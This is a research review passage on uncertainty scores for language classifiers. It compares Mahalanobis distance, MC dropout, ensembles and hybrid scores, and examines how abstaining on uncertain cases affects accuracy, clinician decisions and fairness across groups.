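The 2022 paper acknowledges that the theory behind spectral normalisation doesn't generally cover self-attention, which Transformers use. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, notes that standard self-attention has no overall limit on how far it can stretch distances. Normalising one layer above it can't supply that limit. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) tries to fix this by replacing the self-attention function with one designed to satisfy both bounds. Support for the 2022 method, as for MC dropout in Transformers, has to come from experiments.

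### Results on classification and entity recognition

The table gives RCC-AUC for ELECTRA, where lower is better. The last column treats each word in CoNLL-2003 as a separate prediction.

| Method | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| Softmax response, confident-error penalty | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
| DDPP selected by neurons, probability variance | 22.3 | 16.7 | 49.8 | 6.1 |
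| MC dropout in all layers, probability variance | 14.0 | 12.9 | 44.4 | 6.3 |
| Deep ensemble, sampled maximum probability | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, spectral normalisation | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 | 7.2 |
| The same with the metric penalty | 12.0 | 12.1 | 39.4 | 6.9 |

On the three classification tasks, the normalised distance roughly matched or beat MC dropout with 20 passes and an ensemble of five networks, while needing only one pass through one network. Adding the metric penalty lowered RCC-AUC on MRPC to 12.0, 46% below softmax response. That gap is partly due to the instability of softmax response on MRPC, but the advantage also appears on SST-2 and CoLA, where softmax response varied less. Results were similar for DeBERTa, where the normalised distance lowered RCC-AUC from 19.4 to 12.4 on MRPC, from 17.8 to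 11.1 on SST-2 and from 64.1 to 52.5 on CoLA.

Most of the gain came from the Mahalanobis distance rather than from spectral normalisation. The distance alone reached 13.7 on MRPC, and normalisation improved this by only 0.3. Normalisation helped more on SST-2 and CoLA, by 1.3 and 1.7, but these differences are within one standard deviation. The gap in the theory therefore matters less in practice, since the method works nearly as well without the step the theory is meant to justify.

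Liu and colleagues' own method replaces the classifier's output layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, it scored 14.5 on MRPC and 16.1 on SST-2, both worse than plain Mahalanobis distance, and 52.0 on CoLA, worse than softmax response.

The methods that need little computation did not work well for entity recognition. On single words, only the deep ensemble clearly beat softmax response for ELECTRA, scoring 4.0 in its best version against 6.1 (lower is better). Plain Mahalanobis distance scored 10.3, and normalisation and the penalties lowered this only to about 7. One possible reason is that most words in a text aren't names, so a single class covers nearly the whole vocabulary, and distance from the centre of such a varied class may be a poor predictor of errors. With DeBERTa,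 the distance did slightly better than softmax response, but the ensemble was again much better.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored whole sentences, counting a sentence as wrong if any of its words had the wrong label. The methods that need less compute did somewhat better here. With ELECTRA, softmax response got 18.8, the normalised distance 17.3 and DDPP without a penalty 16.8, while MC dropout got 15.8 and the best ensemble 13.2. DDPP came close to full MC dropout and beat softmax response, which it had only matched on single words. The original DPP masks did slightly better than DDPP, at 16.2, so the second selection step didn't contribute to that result.

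### Distances for generated text

Shelmanov and several of his co-authors later adapted the distance to language models that write whole answers. Distances computed from one representation of an entire answer had done little better than chance. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues instead measure a distance for each token, a word or piece of a word, at every layer of the model. They use tokens from good answers as the reference, average the distances over each answer, and train a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from these averages. Across eleven data sets, their best versions usually outperformed earlier methods and added 5.3–7.6% to the running time, compared with 315–700% for methods that generate several answers. However, the regression needs answers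 of known quality, and performance dropped when the test task differed from the training tasks.

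## Whether abstaining on uncertain cases makes deployment safer

An uncertainty score prevents no harm until somebody acts on it. Shelmanov and his co-authors argue that acting on it makes deployment safer, and their argument has four steps:

1. Classifiers will keep making mistakes. Vazhentsev and colleagues call this "inevitable" in their 2022 paper, because models have to deal with ambiguous and incomplete data.
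2. Some of those mistakes cost a lot. The 2022 paper gives clinical medicine as an example.
3. An uncertainty score can find many of them. Shelmanov and colleagues found in 2021 that softmax response already does this fairly well and that MC dropout does it better.
4. Somebody else can handle the flagged cases. The 2021 paper suggests that human experts or a more advanced system could check them, or that the classifier could reject them.

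Shelmanov explicitly linked uncertainty estimation to safety in a May 2024 talk. According to MBZUAI's notice, developers should look beyond accuracy and make sure a system is safe to use, which includes evaluating its reliability and fairness. Shelmanov applied this to large language models, which often make up facts, and proposed using uncertainty scores to detect unreliable answers.

The papers test thoroughly whether scores find mistakes. They mostly assume that whoever receives the flagged cases will handle them well.

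### The 2022 rejection curve

The 2022 paper comes closest to testing the whole argument, in an experiment on MRPC, the paraphrase task. Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the classifier's most uncertain answers with the correct labels, as if a human expert who never makes a mistake had handled them, and measured the resulting accuracy. The table shows the results when this expert handles 20% of the sentence pairs. The figures for a random 20% and for the share of errors caught are calculated from the reported accuracies, assuming that every method starts from 88.4%.

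| How the system picks the 20% | Accuracy | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 88.4% | 0% |
| At random | 90.7% | 20% |
| Softmax response | 94.7% | 54% |
| Normalised Mahalanobis distance | 95.2% | 59% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.6% | 62% |
| MC dropout | 96.0% | 66% |

Softmax response provides most of the benefit and needs no extra computation. It beats random selection by 4 points, and MC dropout adds another 1.3. On a test set of about 400 pairs, that extra gain amounts to roughly five pairs, though Vazhentsev and colleagues say it can be crucial in safety-critical applications. Some of the gain probably comes from the confident-error penalty, which they used to train the MC dropout network but not the softmax network. On MRPC, that penalty alone greatly improved softmax response.

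Even with a perfect expert, 4% of all pairs still get the wrong answer. The classifier keeps 80% of the pairs, so one in twenty unchecked answers is wrong. These are the errors the classifier is most confident about, so a user who sees the confidence score has little reason to doubt them. Sending the expert 40% of the pairs, chosen by the normalised distance, raises accuracy to 98.5%. This lowers the error rate among unchecked answers to about one in forty but doubles the expert's work.

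### When reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers are not perfect. With MC dropout, the classifier correctly answers 76 of the 80 pairs it keeps out of every 100. If reviewers correctly label a share r of the other 20, then

accuracy = 76% + 20% × r

Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would bring total accuracy to 92% instead of 96%. The classifier itself is right on about 62% of the flagged pairs, so review raises accuracy only if people do better than that. Pairs that are hard for the classifier may also be hard for people, so a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show how much review would help.

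The calculation also assumes that people judge a flagged case as well as they would without a classifier. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned some clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions and others to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

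On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time when working alone, but only 50% of the time when they saw the AI's predictions. Hiding those predictions recovered part of the lost accuracy, which supports abstention. But when clinicians knew that the AI had abstained, they were more likely to leave out a treatment the patient needed, especially if they had never used AI in their work. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

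Abstention changed the clinicians' decisions even though they had confirmed beforehand that it gave no information about whether the patient had the disease. The researchers used the true diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, so the detector was better than any real uncertainty score. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison with working alone.

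*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports a similar problem with wildlife-conservation data. People's accuracy depended on whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew the system had deferred to them. Testing a classifier and its reviewers separately can therefore give the wrong estimate of how well they will work together.

### Ambiguous texts and hybrid scores

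The benefit of human review is harder to evaluate on ambiguous texts. If people disagree about whether a comment is toxic, another reviewer only adds one more opinion. Review can still make sense, since moderators can consider context or apply a platform's policy. But the accuracy gain calculated by assuming a perfect labeller is a poor guide to how much better their decisions would be than the classifier's.

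Vazhentsev and colleagues designed a score for ambiguous tasks in their 2023 paper. They argue that Mahalanobis distance mostly captures epistemic uncertainty and softmax response mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty. Their Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification (HUQ) combines the two by comparing each new text with a reference set:

- If the text is close to the training data and its softmax response is not especially high, its score is its softmax rank among the reference texts that are also close.
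- If the text is close to the training data but its softmax response is very high, its score is its softmax rank among all the reference texts.
- If the text is further away, its score is (1 − α) × its distance rank + α × its softmax rank, where α is between 0 and 1.

Using ranks puts distances and probabilities on the same scale. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 texts, 200 of them close to the training data. A clear, familiar comment might rank 50th among those 200 and score 50. An ambiguous but familiar one might rank 950th among all 1,000 and score 950. An unfamiliar comment with a distance rank of 900 and a softmax rank of 300 would score 600 if α is 0.5. Developers choose α and the thresholds using labelled data held out from training.

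The table shows ELECTRA's RCC-AUC scores, and lower scores are better. ParaDetox, ToxiGen and Jigsaw are toxicity data sets. The 20 Newsgroups task is to sort posts by subject, and the Amazon task is to predict ratings from reviews.

| Data set | Softmax response | Mahalanobis distance | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw | 112.1 | 101.0 | 95.1 |
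| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

On ParaDetox, the distance accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and HUQ's further gain is well within the variation between training runs. On Amazon reviews, the distance is 33% worse than softmax response, while HUQ is about equal to it. Combining the scores helps most clearly on 20 Newsgroups, where HUQ beats both by a wide margin. Elsewhere, its main benefit is to make a developer less likely to choose the wrong score. HUQ adds less than 5% to the running time, compared with 400% for a deep ensemble.

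HUQ helps less when the texts a classifier receives differ from its training data, as they often do after deployment. To measure this difference, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell training texts from test texts. It almost completely failed on ParaDetox and ToxiGen, where a version of HUQ improved on the two uncertainty measures it combines by 4.6% and 11%. On Amazon reviews, the second classifier reached an F1 score of 0.75, and HUQ improved on the two measures by only 0.3%.

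The 2023 paper's explanation is that most errors in such data come from unfamiliar texts, which distance scores already handle well. That doesn't fit the Amazon result, where the distance score did much worse than softmax response. Vazhentsev and Khamadeev acknowledge in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts* that shifted data remains an open problem for the method.

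### Tests on medical records

The team later tested the scores in medicine. In *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025), Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues used hospital records to predict deaths and assign diagnosis codes. They also predicted diagnoses from nine million records of outpatient visits in a large European city.

The table shows how well each score works for choosing which cases to reject, at rejection rates up to 50%. A value of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 is the best possible. For diagnosis coding, where a record can have several codes, the values are based on F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added codes.

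| Score | Mortality | Outpatient diagnosis | Diagnosis coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| MC dropout, probability variance | 0.49 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| MC dropout, sampled maximum probability | 0.48 | 0.44 | −0.23 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| HUQ with Mahalanobis distance | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| HUQ with an outlier-resistant distance | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
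| HUQ-2 with Mahalanobis distance | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

MC dropout was the best method for detecting errors in mortality prediction, but it was worse than random on diagnosis coding. A hospital that chose it because of the mortality results would have made its coding system worse by abstaining. The hybrid scores were more consistent, but none was best on every task.

HUQ-2 is a new version that the paper introduces to remove HUQ's abrupt changes between its three cases. For N reference texts, it uses the distance rank D and the softmax rank S:

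score = (1 − α) × D² × (1 − S/(cN)) + α × S² × (1 − D/(cN))

Squaring gives high ranks more weight, and c is 1, 2 or 3, chosen on held-out data. When c is 1, a text with the highest rank on both measures gets a score of zero, as if it were the most certain of all. Developers who use HUQ-2 should check for this, since a text that is both unfamiliar and ambiguous is an obvious candidate for review.

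Rejecting the 40% most uncertain outpatient cases raised the classifier's accuracy by 15%. This is a large improvement, but accuracy started below 50%, and roughly a third or more of the remaining diagnoses were still wrong, so the classifier was not reliable enough to use unsupervised. Vazhentsev and colleagues also warn that no method they tested can guarantee high uncertainty for a wrong prediction.

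A system can also withhold individual diagnosis codes instead of whole records. This consistently improved accuracy, and withholding 10% of the codes improved F1 more than rejecting 10% of the records. But at higher rates F1 dropped sharply, because using the same threshold for every code discarded too many correct diagnoses of some conditions. Accuracy didn't reflect this problem because most of the 50 possible codes don't apply to a given patient. A hospital that judged a rule's safety by accuracy could therefore miss more diagnoses.

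The researchers also tried to detect depression and anxiety from people's writing. On essays by people with and without depression, softmax response scored 0.53 and the best hybrid 0.57. On the other four data sets, the best scores were between 0.11 and 0.24, and most had a standard deviation about as large as the score. On one anxiety data set, softmax response scored −0.29, clearly worse than random. These data sets contain only 190 to 557 people, so the results are weak evidence about which method to use.

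All of these tests used past records with known answers. They show that some scores can find a classifier's errors in medical texts, but nobody measured whether doctors made better decisions or patients had better outcomes.

### Differences between groups

Abstention can improve average accuracy while doing little for the people a classifier serves worst. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested softmax response on two text and three image data sets. They chose data in which classifiers tend to rely on misleading cues, such as a mention of Christianity when judging whether a comment is toxic. They compared accuracy on examples where the cue matched the label with accuracy on examples where it didn't.

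Average accuracy rose on every data set as the classifier abstained more, but the results for the worst group were mixed. On photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell. On MultiNLI, a natural language inference task, abstaining on half of all examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. MC dropout gave similar results.

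The worst groups had unusually many confident errors, which abstention does not catch. Vazhentsev and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper that mislabelled data and data that reproduces stereotypes can also have low uncertainty. For example, if annotators had wrongly marked posts in a dialect as toxic, a classifier could learn to do the same with high confidence, and abstaining on uncertain cases would not send those posts to a moderator.

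One response is to reduce the classifier's bias before using it. Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy across groups, and abstention then helped every group. But this kind of training could also make uncertainty scores less reliable. Kuzmin, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Debiased Models*, examined this problem with Shelmanov as a co-author. They combined seven debiasing methods with several uncertainty scores on two tasks:

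- predicting whether a tweet is happy or sad, with tweets in Standard American English and African American English
- predicting a person's profession from a biography, with gender as the protected attribute

Their fairness measure compares how often the classifier correctly recognises members of a class in each group. They tested every combination on data with the same group imbalance as the training data and on data with equal numbers from each group within every class.

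On the imbalanced data, debiasing often harmed the uncertainty scores more than accuracy. Two methods reduced accuracy on the biographies by only 0.9% and 1.5% but made RCC-AUC more than 25% and 34% worse, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed most of the damage. On the balanced data, the damage largely disappeared for the biographies, and for the tweets debiasing improved accuracy, fairness and RCC-AUC together. Bias partly improves a classifier's results on imbalanced test data, because the same stereotypes help it guess the labels. Weighting training examples to balance the groups gave the best compromise in both settings.

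Kuzmin and colleagues also found that fairness generally rose as the system referred more cases. This seems to contradict Jones and colleagues because the two teams measured fairness differently. Kuzmin and colleagues replaced rejected answers with correct labels, as if a perfect reviewer had corrected them, so referring more cases gradually closed the fairness gap. Jones and colleagues looked only at the answers the classifier kept, which is closer to what people would experience if reviewers are slow, biased or absent.

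Retraining isn't always possible. Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, propose correcting a trained classifier's most biased predictions instead of rejecting them. They use LEACE, a method that removes information about a protected attribute from the network's internal representation, and keep the new answer only where debiasing changes the probabilities a lot. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

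change = Σ_c p(c) ln(p(c) / q(c))

Here p and q are the class probabilities before and after debiasing. If the probabilities go from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the change is 0.23, but if they go to (0.88, 0.12), it is 0.002. The table shows the results on balanced tweet data, where 100 is the best score for both measures.

| Predictions debiased | Fairness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 71.9 |
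| All | 77.6 | 73.0 |
| Those with the highest softmax response | 77.0 | 74.0 |
| Those that debiasing changes most | 87.5 | 73.7 |

Choosing by uncertainty improved fairness much less than choosing by the change in probabilities, so a score that finds errors may be poor at finding bias. With imbalanced data, the method raised fairness on the tweets from 61.8 to 77.2 but lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 71.8%. It also needs some examples labelled with the protected attribute, which many organisations don't have.

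*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that uncertainty is often higher for under-represented groups, so a system that abstains when uncertain is more likely to refer their cases. Referral could help them if a careful person takes over, or harm them if it means a delay or no service.

Abstention rates do not always differ much between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how students will answer questions and abstain on 20% of cases overall. The models abstained on 19–22% of cases for every gender category, but on 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones. The paper notes that equal rates would require a separate threshold for each group.

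Such thresholds would make the system accept riskier predictions for the groups that are hardest to classify. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) instead limits the error rate in every group, so groups with more errors receive fewer answers. If a classifier is less accurate for one group, changing the thresholds can equalise error rates or abstention rates across groups, but usually not both.
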